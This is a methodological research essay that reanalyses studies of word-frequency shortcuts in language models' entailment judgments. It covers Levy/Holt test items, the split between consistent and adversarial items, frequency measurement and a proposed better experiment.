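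In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of difficulty. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite questions in more common and less common words and kept the versions that three annotators judged to have the same meaning. On school mathematics problems, the common wording raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 63.55% to 71.54% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 80.49% to 88.75%. On commonsense questions, the gains were about 2 points. The versions of the mathematics problems with less common words were also harder to read on a standard grade-level measure, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference.

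Lu and colleagues also recommend common wording for fine-tuning, but the support for this is weaker. They trained a Qwen model to translate English into four languages and scored the results with two measures, which gave eight comparisons. Training on common wording beat training on rare wording in five of them, and ordering the common-worded examples from rarest to most common gave the best score in all eight. They didn't test entailment, and they would have to change the premise and hypothesis separately to learn anything about the frequency cue.

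*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) comes closer to testing whether models know what rare verbs mean. White and Arase built pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", in versions with common, rare and very rare words. Seven pretrained models assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with rare words. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58, which makes each word about 13 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. Yet the share of pairs in which a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points.

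So a model can assign a sentence low probability and still judge it correctly. The average loss is small, but some losses are larger, mostly where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. Accuracy fell by about 14 points on one set of pairs that required knowing which verbs can be made passive, for instance that people can be "lauded" but not "toiled". On the types of sentence where the models declined, the accuracy of three native speakers also fell, from 97.7% to 87.7%, counting only the items they felt able to judge. Levy/Holt tests knowledge of particular verbs too, so rare verbs may well make its items harder, but we can't tell from these results which direction of entailment a model would then favour.

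*FreqBLiMP* also compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the same models. When White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable, very rare words lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 4.5 points both before and after instruction tuning. The drop was 1.6 points before and 1.4 after for Gemma-4-31B, and 1.6 before and 1.2 after for Qwen2.5-72B. Instruction tuning hardly changed this kind of sensitivity to frequency, which fits the view that pretraining is its main source.

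An inference task gives a more negative result. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests what models infer about unfamiliar entities from connectives, the words that link one statement to another. The models' scores did not correlate significantly with how common a connective was, and instruction tuning barely improved them. This task is closer to entailment than grammar or translation is, but the result concerns the frequency of the connective, not the difference in frequency between two predicates.

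Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a theory of how pretraining frequencies could override what a prompt says. One of their examples is a person who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Short distances usually go with walking, so many models recommend it, although the car has to be at the car wash. In simplified notation, the theory gives the odds of the wrong answer $y_s$ against the right answer $y^*$ for a prompt $z$ as roughly at least

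$$\frac{P(y_s \mid z)}{P(y^* \mid z)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{P(y_s \mid z, s)}{P(y^* \mid z, *)}$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are how common the misleading and the correct associations were in pretraining, and the last fraction compares how strongly each association leads to its answer. If the misleading association was common enough, the model gives the wrong answer. But this result follows almost immediately from Hu and colleagues' assumption that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two associations, which would be false for a model that reads the prompt carefully.

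Their experiments used much more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. Given only the names, the models picked the wrong person in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In many of these cases, they had correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts. When the researchers supplied both scientists' profiles, the error rate never exceeded 3.4%.

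A simple preference for the more common option doesn't explain these mistakes. Hu and colleagues estimated each scientist's fame from the length, links and page views of their Wikipedia article, and every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning erred in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. The researchers think the models follow associations between a person and a particular award, field or institution, but they couldn't measure how often any of these associations appeared in the pretraining data.

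## What a wider gap between consistent and adversarial items shows

Cheng and colleagues take a wider gap between consistent and adversarial items as a sign that a model relies more on word frequency, but the gap can widen whether the model improves or gets worse. If a model scores 70 on consistent items and 60 on adversarial ones, its gap doubles if it improves to 80 on consistent items and stays at 60 on adversarial ones. The gap also doubles if both scores fall, to 65 and 45.

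The table splits each change that Cheng and colleagues measured into its two parts, in points of AUC.

| Training | Model | Consistent | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment-graph data | LLaMA-3-8B | +11.2 | +0.8 | +10.4 |
| | Mistral-7B | +18.3 | +1.6 | +16.7 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | +7.3 | −2.8 | +10.1 |
| | LLaMA-3-70B | +1.0 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| RTE | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.0 | −4.3 | +4.2 |
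| | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | −0.4 | −3.3 | +2.9 |
| MNLI | LLaMA-3-8B | −1.7 | −2.8 | +1.2 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | +0.6 | −3.1 | +3.7 |

Training on the entailment-graph data widened the smaller models' gaps mainly by raising their scores on consistent items, while training on RTE and MNLI widened gaps mainly by lowering scores on adversarial items.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers, dividing shortcut learning into promotion of the misleading feature and degradation of the feature that should decide the answer. The earlier layers mostly picked up the misleading feature, and the later layers mostly lost the useful one. Language models may not work the same way, but the distinction is useful here because only promotion matches what people usually mean by learning a shortcut.

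### What each explanation predicts

If fine-tuning improved only inference, both scores should rise. The adversarial score should rise at least as much as the consistent one, since the model has more mistakes to correct there, so the gap should not widen.

*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in a competition on judging whether arguments are logically valid. It compares a small language model that judged the arguments directly with a system in which the same model only translated them into logical notation and a theorem prover did the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 95.8%, and because the second system reasoned better, it relied less on plausibility. The content effect, which measures how much an argument's plausibility sways the answers, fell from 14.7 to 2.3.

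If fine-tuning strengthened only the frequency cue, the consistent score should rise and the adversarial score should fall by about the same amount.

The results match neither prediction well. Both scores rose in only two of the eight rows, and in those two the gain on adversarial items was less than a tenth of the gain on consistent ones. These gains are far too uneven to reflect a general improvement in inference. The scores moved in opposite directions in three rows, but by similar amounts only for LLaMA-3-70B, where both changed by about a point.

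The explanation that fine-tuning only strengthened the frequency shortcut fails most clearly for the two models that gained the most. If LLaMA-3-8B had gained its 11 points on consistent items only by following frequency more often, its adversarial score should have dropped from 62 to about 50. Mistral-7B's should have dropped from 57 to about 39, well below chance. Instead, both scores rose slightly. The tuned models may have learned to follow frequency more often and also learned something else that offset the resulting errors, so their answers to adversarial items may have changed even though their scores barely did.

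### Two rates behind two scores

A simple model shows how this could happen. It is only an illustration and comes from none of the entailment studies. Suppose that a language model infers the right answer to an item with probability $q$. When it doesn't, it follows the frequency cue with probability $r$, and otherwise it guesses. Its accuracy on consistent items ($C$) and adversarial items ($A$) is then

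$$C = q + (1-q)\left(r + \frac{1-r}{2}\right), \qquad A = q + (1-q)\,\frac{1-r}{2}$$

Adding the two equations gives $q$, and subtracting them gives $r$:

$$q = C + A - 1, \qquad r = \frac{C - A}{1 - q}$$

Psychologists use essentially the same calculation, called process dissociation, to separate deliberate from automatic responses. In *Racial bias in implicit danger associations generalizes to older male targets*, people saw a face and then judged whether an object was a gun or a tool. A racial stereotype favoured the right answer on some trials and the wrong one on others. The researchers estimated controlled processing as the rate of correct answers on the first kind of trial minus the error rate on the second, which equals $C + A - 1$. *Executive function underlies both perspective selection and calculation* applies the formula to people who must report what they see while ignoring what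 an avatar sees.

If we treat AUC as accuracy, $q$ for the untuned LLaMA-3-8B is 0.740 + 0.617 − 1, or 0.36, and $r$ is 0.123 / 0.64, or 0.19. The model would infer the answer to 36 of 100 items, follow the cue on 12 and guess on the rest. After training on the entailment-graph data, it would infer the answer to 48 and follow the cue on 23. The table gives $q$ and then $r$ for every model.

| Model | Untuned | Entailment-graph data | RTE | MNLI |
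|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.36, 0.19 | 0.48, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.43, 0.33 | 0.35, 0.17 | 0.36, 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.42, 0.43 | | |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.35 | | |

On this reading, the entailment-graph data taught the three smaller models to infer more often, but also to follow the cue more often when they couldn't infer. Fine-tuning would then have both taught inference and strengthened a shortcut.

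MNLI training instead lowered LLaMA-3-8B's inference rate and barely changed its cue rate. The gap grew because the model inferred the answer to fewer items and so relied on the cue for more of them. If the cue rate had stayed at exactly 0.19, the lower inference rate alone would have reduced the two scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points, and the actual reductions were 1.7 and 2.8. This result is therefore almost no evidence that MNLI strengthened the frequency habit, although Cheng and colleagues count it as support for their conclusion. RTE training slightly raised the same model's cue rate, and both datasets raised the DeepSeek model's.

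LLaMA-3-70B comes closest to pure cue learning, with no change in $q$ and a small rise in $r$. It also had the highest cue rate before tuning. It could infer more answers than the smaller models, but seems to have relied on word frequency more often when it couldn't infer the answer.

### How far the illustration can be trusted

The rates above assume an order for the steps, and reversing it changes the figures but not the pattern. *ABrox*, a paper on statistical software, compares two models of the gun-and-tool task. In one, as above, the automatic response matters only when deliberate control fails. In the other, the automatic response comes first, and control operates only when there is no automatic response. If the frequency cue comes first, the cue rate equals the gap and rises from 0.12 to 0.23 for LLaMA-3-8B after training on the entailment-graph data. The inference rate, now $2A/(1-r)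 - 1$, rises from 0.41 to 0.62. After MNLI training, the cue rate is 0.13 and the inference rate is 0.36.

Treating AUC as accuracy is a more serious problem. A model that ranked items purely by frequency would score 100 and about 31, and the formula would give it an inference rate of 0.31 even though it infers nothing. A stronger cue can therefore raise $q$ artificially, which may explain some of the apparent gain in inference.

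One way to check is to use a statistical model that predicts AUC directly. Suppose the language model's confidence in "entailed" is the sum of a contribution from meaning, a contribution from frequency and normally distributed noise. Let $m$ be how much meaning raises the average confidence on entailments above the average on non-entailments, in standard deviations of the noise, and let $f$ be how much frequency does so on consistent items. Frequency has the opposite effect on adversarial items, so the total separation is $m + f$ on consistent items and $m - f$ on adversarial ones.

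For LLaMA-3-8B, the values estimated from the AUC scores rise from about 0.71 to 0.99 for $m$ and from about 0.24 to 0.49 for $f$ after training on the entailment-graph data. After MNLI training, $m$ is about 0.62 and $f$ is about 0.26. So the pattern also holds with AUC, at least if the noise is roughly normal.

Neither calculation can show that $q$ or $m$ reflects inference. Anything that helps equally on both groups counts towards them, including surface cues unrelated to frequency. McKenna and colleagues had the same problem with the performance that remained after they controlled for memory and frequency. They wrote that it might come from "other undiscovered biases or possibly generalising inference capability".

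### Gains and shortcuts in other tasks

Research on other tasks makes it more plausible that a model can learn a skill and a shortcut together. *Complexity Matters* (2024) studied networks trained on data with both a useful feature and a misleading one. The networks learned both at the same time, at rates that depended on how complex each feature was and how well the misleading one predicted the label. They also kept the misleading feature after learning the useful one well.

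In *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) measured both kinds of learning directly in video models. They trained the models to answer multiple-choice questions about short clips of actions, after removing every question that the untuned model could reliably answer without the clip. Fine-tuning raised one model's accuracy from 49.1% to 89.6% with the video and from 19.3% to 49.8% without it. The model had learned to exploit the wording of the options, but the benefit from the video also grew, from about 30 points to 40.

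On a second test, with other videos and freely written options, accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%, while accuracy without it rose from 21.3% to 38.3%. So the same fine-tuning added a shortcut to a real gain on the first test, but on the second the shortcut replaced part of the model's use of the video. Levy/Holt items are close in form to the entailment-graph data. Even if LLaMA-3-8B learned some inference along with the cue, it could rely more on the cue, relative to inference, for sentences that look less like its training pairs.

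Shin and colleagues also restricted the fine-tuning so it couldn't change how the models responded to the patterns of internal activity that text alone produced. The models kept nearly all of their gain on the first test while their reliance on the shortcut grew much less, so in this case the gain didn't depend on the shortcut. They improved more than ordinarily tuned models on unfamiliar tests.

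Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, found something similar in trained language models. They split fine-tuning's change to each weight matrix into components, ordered by size, and deleted the smallest. On a dataset of online comments, this cut the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. The same test would take little compute on the models from Cheng and colleagues, whose adapters have at most eight components per matrix, though it might not work on so few. If deleting some components narrowed the frequency gap without lowering the overall score, the cue couldn't be the whole source of the gain.

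An adversarial score also measures only what a model uses, which may be less than what it has learned. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers in the ordinary way, then retrained only the last layer on balanced data where the shortcut no longer worked. On pictures of birds whose backgrounds usually matched the species, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 68.8% to 91.1%. A method designed to avoid the shortcut during training reached 90% after the same retraining. The pattern was similar on their other datasets, including MNLI, where the shortcut was to associate words like "never" with contradiction. The ordinary classifiers had learned the useful features but given them too little weight. LLaMA-3-8B could likewise have learned more about verbs than its adversarial score of 62.5 suggests.

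### Learning that works in one direction

The two-rate model assumes that the language model infers equally well on both groups of items. Without that assumption, the scores of the tuned LLaMA-3-8B have another explanation. If its cue rate stayed at 0.19 after training on the entailment-graph data, then it inferred 63% of the consistent items and 37% of the adversarial ones, compared with 36% of each before training. This explanation fits both scores exactly as well, with no increase in the use of frequency.

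The training data makes this plausible, because its frequency cue is so strong that most of the valid rules presumably ran from a rarer verb to a more common one. A model could learn from these rules that assassinated people die, and many similar facts, without learning much about entailments from common verbs to rarer ones. Its inference would then really improve, but mainly on consistent items, and it would rely on frequency no more than before.

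Items with random premises could help to separate the two explanations. A model that has come to rely on frequency should tend to accept a hypothesis with a common verb even when the premise is unrelated, but learning particular rules should not cause this. Repeating McKenna and colleagues' random-premise test of frequency before and after tuning would show whether this tendency had grown.

### Unequal difficulty, scales and ceilings

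Adversarial items may also be harder. If the untuned LLaMA-3-8B could infer 48% of the consistent items and 23% of the adversarial ones and guessed the rest, it would have its 12-point gap without using frequency. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people and models were accurate on simple entailment questions, and the content of the statements made little difference. On harder logical problems they were less accurate, and content mattered much more. The size of a gap therefore depends on how hard the items are as well as on the bias.

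Comparing scores before and after training controls for a difference in difficulty only if training, without a stronger shortcut, would add the same number of points to both groups, and it may not. If many consistent items were slightly too hard for the untuned model and most adversarial items were far too hard, a modest improvement in inference would raise scores mainly on the consistent items. Wrong labels concentrated in the adversarial group would have a similar effect.

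Whether two influences appear to interact also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. *Discourse on measurement* gives the example of memory, where two influences can have additive effects on the strength of a memory and still appear to interact in the probability of recalling it, because the relation between strength and probability isn't linear. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* makes the same point about any response measured as a probability, since probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

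For example, after fine-tuning on MNLI, LLaMA-3-8B's error, measured as the distance from a perfect score, grew from 26.0 to 27.7 on consistent items and from 38.3 to 41.1 on adversarial ones. These are increases of 6% and 7%, so the gap barely widens in proportional terms. The effect of the entailment-graph data holds up much better by this measure, since it cut the same model's error by 43% on consistent items and by 2% on adversarial ones.

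*Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains that rescaling scores without changing their order can remove such an interaction if and only if the lines on its graph don't cross. The lines for tuned and untuned models cross when training raises one score and lowers the other. This happens for the DeepSeek model after training on either the entailment-graph data or MNLI, and for LLaMA-3-70B. In those cases, if the small changes are real, no scale could make the two groups of items respond alike. Some scale could in the other five rows, but for LLaMA-3-8B and the entailment-graph data it would have to treat a rise from 61.7 to 62.5 as equal to one from 74 to 85.

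A ceiling on scores should narrow the gap, the opposite of what was observed, because consistent scores are closer to the maximum. These data may have a ceiling, since three of the four models scored between 83.6 and 85.3 on consistent items after training on the entailment-graph data. LLaMA-3-70B started at 84.25 and may have had little room to improve, which weakens the evidence that larger models resist the cue. But its adversarial score fell by less than a point, and a ceiling on consistent items wouldn't have prevented a larger drop.

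Chance could account for some of the smaller changes. Kartáč and colleagues calculated how large a content effect an unbiased system would show by accident. For a system with accuracy $a$ and $N$ items in each of the four groups, the expected value is about

$$200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

With about 48 items per group, an unbiased system that was right 98% of the time would still show an effect of about 2.3 points. Only four entries in the competition's main task had effects clearly larger than chance would produce.

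The formula doesn't apply directly to the frequency gap, and Cheng and colleagues don't report how many items were in each group. McKenna and colleagues' split had 220 adversarial items, and an accuracy of 60% on that many items has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing a model before and after training on the same items is more precise, but the falls of 3 or 4 points after RTE and MNLI training still need error bars. The gains of 11 and 18 points on the larger, consistent group are very unlikely to be due to chance.

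### Grouping the items differently

Psychologists who study belief bias have debated at length what differences like these mean. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes a classic experiment in which people accepted 92% of both the valid and the invalid arguments when the conclusions were believable. When the conclusions were unbelievable, people accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. For decades, most researchers took such results to mean that people reason less well about believable conclusions.

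Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. They separately measured how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments and how readily they answered "valid" overall. Believability made people readier to answer "valid" but had no general effect on how well they distinguished the arguments, although the pattern varied with their reasoning skills. The old conclusion came partly from treating differences in acceptance rates as a direct measure of reasoning.

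Their approach suggests a better use of the Levy/Holt scores. Researchers could group the items by whether the more common predicate is in the hypothesis or the premise, instead of by whether they are consistent or adversarial. The frequency cue would then favour the same answer for every item in a group, so its direction couldn't help a model tell entailments from non-entailments. If a model ranked the items within each group better after tuning, it would have learned something beyond that direction, though it could still be using the size of the frequency difference or some other cue.

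Under McKenna and colleagues' split, the group with more common hypotheses would contain 486 entailments and 110 non-entailments, so the scores would need correcting for the high share of entailments. Cheng and colleagues could do this without retraining or retesting any model if they kept the models' confidence in each answer.

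## Whether the test set and the frequency measure can bear the conclusion

The main scores in this dispute come from Levy/Holt's 1,784 directional test items, which researchers divided using general word-frequency lists. Li and colleagues warned about the items in 2022, three years before the frequency study, but the frequency lists have received less scrutiny.

### The 2022 warning

In *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, Li and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa and BERT could learn the direction of entailment. They used templates to join each pair of statements into one sentence, such as "John shopped in IKEA, which means that John went to IKEA", and trained the models to classify it. They also sorted the Levy/Holt dataset into four groups.

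| Group | Example | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional entailments | "shopped in", so "went to" | 251 | 892 |
| Directional non-entailments | "went to", so "shopped in" | 251 | 892 |
| Paraphrases | "arrived at", so "got to" | 615 | 1,939 |
| Unrelated | "shopped in", so "fell ill in" | 3,255 | 9,198 |

The first two groups form the directional subset. The other two form a symmetric subset, where a model only has to recognise that two predicates mean nearly the same thing. The next table gives RoBERTa's normalised AUC for each combination of training and test data.

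| Test data | Trained on directional pairs | Trained on symmetric pairs | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | 82.9 | 0.2 | 46.4 |
| Symmetric | 9.9 | 79.1 | 84.8 |
| Full | 24.7 | 61.3 | 77.7 |

RoBERTa scored higher on the directional subset (82.9) than on the symmetric one (79.1), although people find direction much harder to judge. The model trained on the directional subset scored only 9.9 on symmetric items. Li and colleagues thought either that the two subsets were different tasks for the model or that it had overfitted to the directional one.

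The poor transfer is weaker evidence than it seems. A model trained only on directional pairs never sees unrelated predicates, so its training doesn't teach it to reject them, even if it learns direction perfectly. For transfer the other way, a model that had learned only similarity would be expected to score near zero, because "shopped in" and "went to" are equally similar in either order.

The hypothesis-only test is better evidence of overfitting. The researchers replaced every premise with the word "true" and retrained RoBERTa. It scored 48.9 on the directional subset, over 20 points more than on the symmetric one. The model trained on the full dataset, which was given both statements, scored slightly lower on the directional subset, at 46.4.

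Li and colleagues also had RoBERTa separate paraphrases from directional pairs, which should be easier for a model that can detect the direction of an entailment. It scored 26.9 when the directional pairs were entailments and 45.8 when they were not. They then added a reversed copy of every template, so that the input no longer showed which statement was the premise. RoBERTa still scored 19.8 and 35.6, so the order had added only 7 to 10 points.

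RoBERTa-large and two sizes of BERT gave broadly similar results. Li and colleagues concluded that these models learned directional inference poorly, but said they couldn't settle the question with Levy/Holt, because subtracting a hypothesis-only score from a full score doesn't measure how much real inference a model does.

### The test they built instead

Their replacement, BoOQA (Boolean Open QA), has a Chinese version and an English one, which was made from 7.8 million news articles. They divided the articles into three-day periods and picked pairs of entities mentioned together in at least 15 articles from the same period. They used statements from those articles as the true items. To make false ones, they replaced a term with a more specific one from WordNet, changing "John goes to IKEA" to "John drives to IKEA", for example. They kept the new statement only if neither it nor a synonymous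 one was made about the same pair in that period. The model has to judge whether each statement is true from what else the articles report about the two entities.

Li and colleagues also tried to remove word frequency as a clue. They required predicates in the false statements to pass the same frequency threshold as those in the true ones, and sampled the false statements to match the true ones' frequency distribution. Some clues remained, since a hypothesis-only model trained on BoOQA itself still scored 51.0 on the English version.

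RoBERTa trained on all of Levy/Holt scored 25.6 on English BoOQA. It scored 26.2 with the two-way templates and 25.1 when the training data contained no directional pairs, so it gained nothing from being taught direction. When trained on directional pairs alone, it scored 15.1, slightly worse than an untrained BERT that only compared how similar the statements were (15.9). Three entailment graphs scored between 26.8 and 34.5.

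Levy/Holt's directional subset and BoOQA rank the methods in opposite orders. On the Levy/Holt subset, most of the entailment graphs had an AUC of about 55, close to chance, while RoBERTa did extremely well. Li and colleagues trust BoOQA more because it is far larger, with about 58,500 English test statements. But a program assigns its labels on the assumption that newspapers would have mentioned anything true, and a true event, such as someone driving to IKEA, may go unreported. When the researchers checked 200 English statements by hand, 27 didn't make sense.

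### What carries over to models trained on other data

Li and colleagues trained their models on Levy/Holt, so the models could learn which hypotheses its annotators tended to accept. Cheng and colleagues trained on other datasets, and McKenna and colleagues did no training. Unless Levy/Holt was in the pretraining data, the models in those two studies could not have learned its peculiarities. Clues in the hypotheses alone also seem to transfer badly, since hypothesis-only models trained on parts of Levy/Holt scored between 0.8 and 2.8 on English BoOQA.

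A clue that another training set shares with Levy/Holt would still help. Word frequency is one such clue, and there may be others. EGT2, one of the entailment graphs, relied on a model trained partly on MNLI. It scored best of four graphs on the directional subset (an AUC of 63.3) but worst of three on BoOQA. Li and colleagues suggest that habits of MNLI's annotators may have carried over to Levy/Holt, although they call this speculation.

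The hypothesis-only result also comes partly from the structure of directional pairs, not just from the annotators. In a directional pair, the broader statement is the hypothesis of the entailment and the narrower one is the hypothesis of the non-entailment. Any sign that a hypothesis is broad, such as a common verb, therefore helps to predict the label. The hypothesis-only score of 48.9 corresponds to about 74 in plain AUC, close to the 73.69 that LLaMA-3-8B scored after training on the entailment-graph data. The hypothesis-only model, RoBERTa, had the advantage of training on Levy/Holt, but its result shows that a model can score in the seventies on this test without the premises.

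### A common hypothesis or a more common one

Cheng and colleagues define the frequency cue as a difference between two statements, but a model could exploit it without comparing them. They report that hypotheses in the entailment-graph data have an average predicate frequency of 209.1 when they are entailed and 32.84 when they aren't, so a model that answered "entailed" whenever the hypothesis contained a common verb could do well. In Levy/Holt the corresponding averages are 24.29 and 6.53.

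In MNLI the frequency cue is probably entirely in the hypothesis. Workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so premises can't differ much between labels, and their average frequencies are nearly identical (69.30 and 69.10). In RTE the hypotheses hardly differ (62.24 and 60.09), but the premises of non-entailments have more common predicates than those of entailments (73.01 and 60.89). Models could therefore learn different habits from the three training sets, all of which would look like "frequency bias" on Levy/Holt.

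The consistent and adversarial groups can't easily separate these habits. Suppose a model's confidence in "entailed" depends on the hypothesis's frequency $F_h$ and the premise's frequency $F_p$:

$$s = \alpha F_h - \beta F_p$$

For a pair of predicates $p$ and $q$, the difference between the model's confidence that $p$ entails $q$ and its confidence that $q$ entails $p$ is

$$(\alpha F_q - \beta F_p) - (\alpha F_p - \beta F_q) = (\alpha + \beta)(F_q - F_p)$$

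Only the sum $\alpha + \beta$ matters when ranking an item against its converse, so a model that ignores premise frequency ($\beta = 0$) produces the same order as one that weighs both sides equally. The AUC also compares items from different pairs, so it can partly reflect the difference between these models, but one score per group isn't enough to determine both $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

Some models do prefer common words when there is nothing to compare the words with. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training, score single words. All ten gave significantly higher scores to more common words when the question asked for the best thing, and seven did when it asked for the worst. Positive words tend to be more common, which could explain the first result. After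 an adjustment for this, only two models still showed the effect for "best", while eight showed it for "worst". The researchers suspect that the preference carries over from pretraining.

If NLI fine-tuning strengthens a preference for common hypotheses, the view that frequency is a useful guide to entailment becomes harder to defend. A model that compared the frequencies of the two verbs would at least be estimating which was more general, whereas one that simply favored common hypotheses would accept "Anna said something" after almost any premise.

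### What the frequency figures measure

Cheng and colleagues took their frequencies from WordFreq. According to Speer's *wordfreq*, its English figures combine seven kinds of text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and Reddit, and describe usage up to about 2021. The library gives "the", the most common English word, a frequency of about 0.054, or 5.4% of running text. Cheng and colleagues say they multiplied frequencies by 1,000, which would give "the" a value of 54, so an average of 209.1 for verbs is impossible on that scale. It would be plausible as a count per million words, so they may have misstated the multiplier, which wouldn't affect comparisons between the figures.

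How the frequencies are averaged matters more. Cheng and colleagues appear to have averaged raw frequencies, so a few very common verbs could account for much of the contrast in their tables. For example, if nine hypotheses have verbs that occur 10 times per million words and a tenth has one that occurs 2,000 times, the average is 209, although nine of the ten verbs are fairly rare. Averaging the logarithms, which Speer's library can supply, and converting back gives about 17. The split into consistent and adversarial items is less vulnerable because it depends only on which statement has the higher frequency.

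But that comparison is unreliable when a predicate has several words. Cheng and colleagues give an example of a consistent item in which "The ash is rich with iron" entails "The ash contains iron". They presumably looked up the phrase "is rich with". If they had looked up verbs alone, they would have compared "is", one of the ten most common words in English, with the much rarer "contains", and the item would have been adversarial.

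WordFreq has no counts for phrases, though, and estimates them from the separate words. For two words with frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$, the half-harmonic mean it uses is

$$f = \frac{f_1 f_2}{f_1 + f_2}$$

The estimated frequency of a phrase is always somewhat below that of its rarest word. Speer warns that this method can "hugely over-estimate" the frequency of unusual combinations such as "owl-flavored", which it puts at about two occurrences per million words. For "is rich with", the estimate depends mostly on "rich". Whether "rich" is rarer than "contains" has little to do with which statement makes the stronger claim.

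In 2023, McKenna and colleagues instead reduced words to their base forms, so that "ran" counted as "run", and looked up the whole predicate phrase in Google's scanned books. This measures the frequency of the phrase itself, but long phrases are rare in any collection and their counts are noisy. Partly because of this noise, they discarded the third of items whose two phrases were closest in frequency, which left 1,192 of the 1,784. Cheng and colleagues don't mention excluding close items. If they kept them, a trivial difference between two word counts was enough to decide an item's group.

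Neither source of frequency counts is the text the models trained on. Random errors from this mismatch would only make a real gap look smaller, but a systematic error could create one. Long phrases such as "consists chiefly of" tend to have low counts, so a split by frequency would partly be a split by length, and long phrases may be easier or harder to judge for reasons unrelated to frequency.

### The comparison before and after tuning

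Comparing the models before and after fine-tuning is a fair way to measure the effect of the extra NLI training. But instruction tuning may already have included NLI questions, so the comparison may understate how much NLI data contributes overall to the word-frequency shortcut.

The solved examples in the prompt are another complication, because they include the inference from "drove" to the more common verb "went". The untuned and tuned models were given the same examples, but tuning may have changed how strongly a model responded to them. A simple check would be to replace "drove" and "went" with "taught" and "discussed", where the entailed verb is the rarer one.

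Memory could also explain part of the frequency gap. Broad statements with common verbs may be more likely to be true and familiar, so answering from memory may give the right label more often on frequency-consistent items. GPT-3.5 had an attestation gap of 74 points of normalised AUC. If answering from memory gave the right label on 14% more of the consistent items than of the adversarial ones, that alone would produce a frequency gap of roughly 10 points. McKenna and colleagues masked the names to control for this, and the gap grew, which is good evidence against this explanation for their models. Cheng and colleagues didn't mask names in the frequency study. Still, training on the entailment-graph data made the models rely less on memory, so memory is a better explanation for the gap before tuning than for its growth afterwards.

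There is also some doubt about how Cheng and colleagues grouped the non-entailments. They give a rule only for entailed pairs, which count as consistent when the hypothesis is more common than the premise. They then describe the adversarial group as cases where the premise is more frequent. But for a non-entailment, a more common premise follows the cue, so the item belongs in the consistent group. If they had put every item with a more common premise in the adversarial group, most of that group would be non-entailments and most of the other group entailments. By McKenna's counts, guessing would then score about 82 on the consistent group and 18 on the adversarial one. Untuned Mistral-7B's scores of 65 and 57 make this very unlikely. They probably classified the non-entailments correctly, but anyone repeating the study would need the exact rule, including how it handles ties.

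In the entailment-graph paper, the full Levy/Holt scores for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B and LLaMA-3-70B equal the average of their consistent and adversarial scores to two decimal places, both before and after tuning. For example, LLaMA-3-70B's untuned scores of 84.25 and 70.55 average 77.40, its score on the full set. An AUC for a full set wouldn't normally equal this average, because it also depends on how items in one group rank against items in the other. Perhaps the researchers calculated the full scores by averaging the other two. If so, the full scores weight the two groups equally, though McKenna and colleagues found over four times as many consistent items as adversarial ones.

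Mistral-7B's averages, 61.27 before tuning and 71.20 after, exactly match its scores on the version with rare names, not its scores on the original items. This suggests that Mistral's results in the frequency study come from the renamed items, which would explain why they looked inconsistent with the earlier paper. The largest increase in the gap would then come from a different test than the other models' results. If this is right, Mistral's 10-point gain with rare names was almost entirely on consistent items, which supports the shortcut view.

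Finally, Cheng and colleagues report one score for each combination of model and training data, on one benchmark. Two training runs on the same data can differ because the adapter starts from random values and the examples arrive in a random order. The difference can be large with small datasets. Li and colleagues' BERT-large model, for example, scored 10.8 at separating paraphrases from directional entailments, but 20.2 when the templates hid the order of the statements, which should only have made the task harder. They had tried 100 training settings for each model and kept the best. Cheng and colleagues' training sets were larger, so their results may be steadier, but only repeated runs could confirm that.

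### A better experiment

A sounder comparison would begin with new test items that express each meaning with both a common verb and a rare one, and that include the converse of every pair.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label | Answer from frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna bought a house | Anna got a house | Entailed | Right |
| Anna got a house | Anna bought a house | Not entailed | Right |
| Anna bought a house | Anna acquired a house | Entailed | Wrong |
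| Anna acquired a house | Anna bought a house | Not entailed | Wrong |

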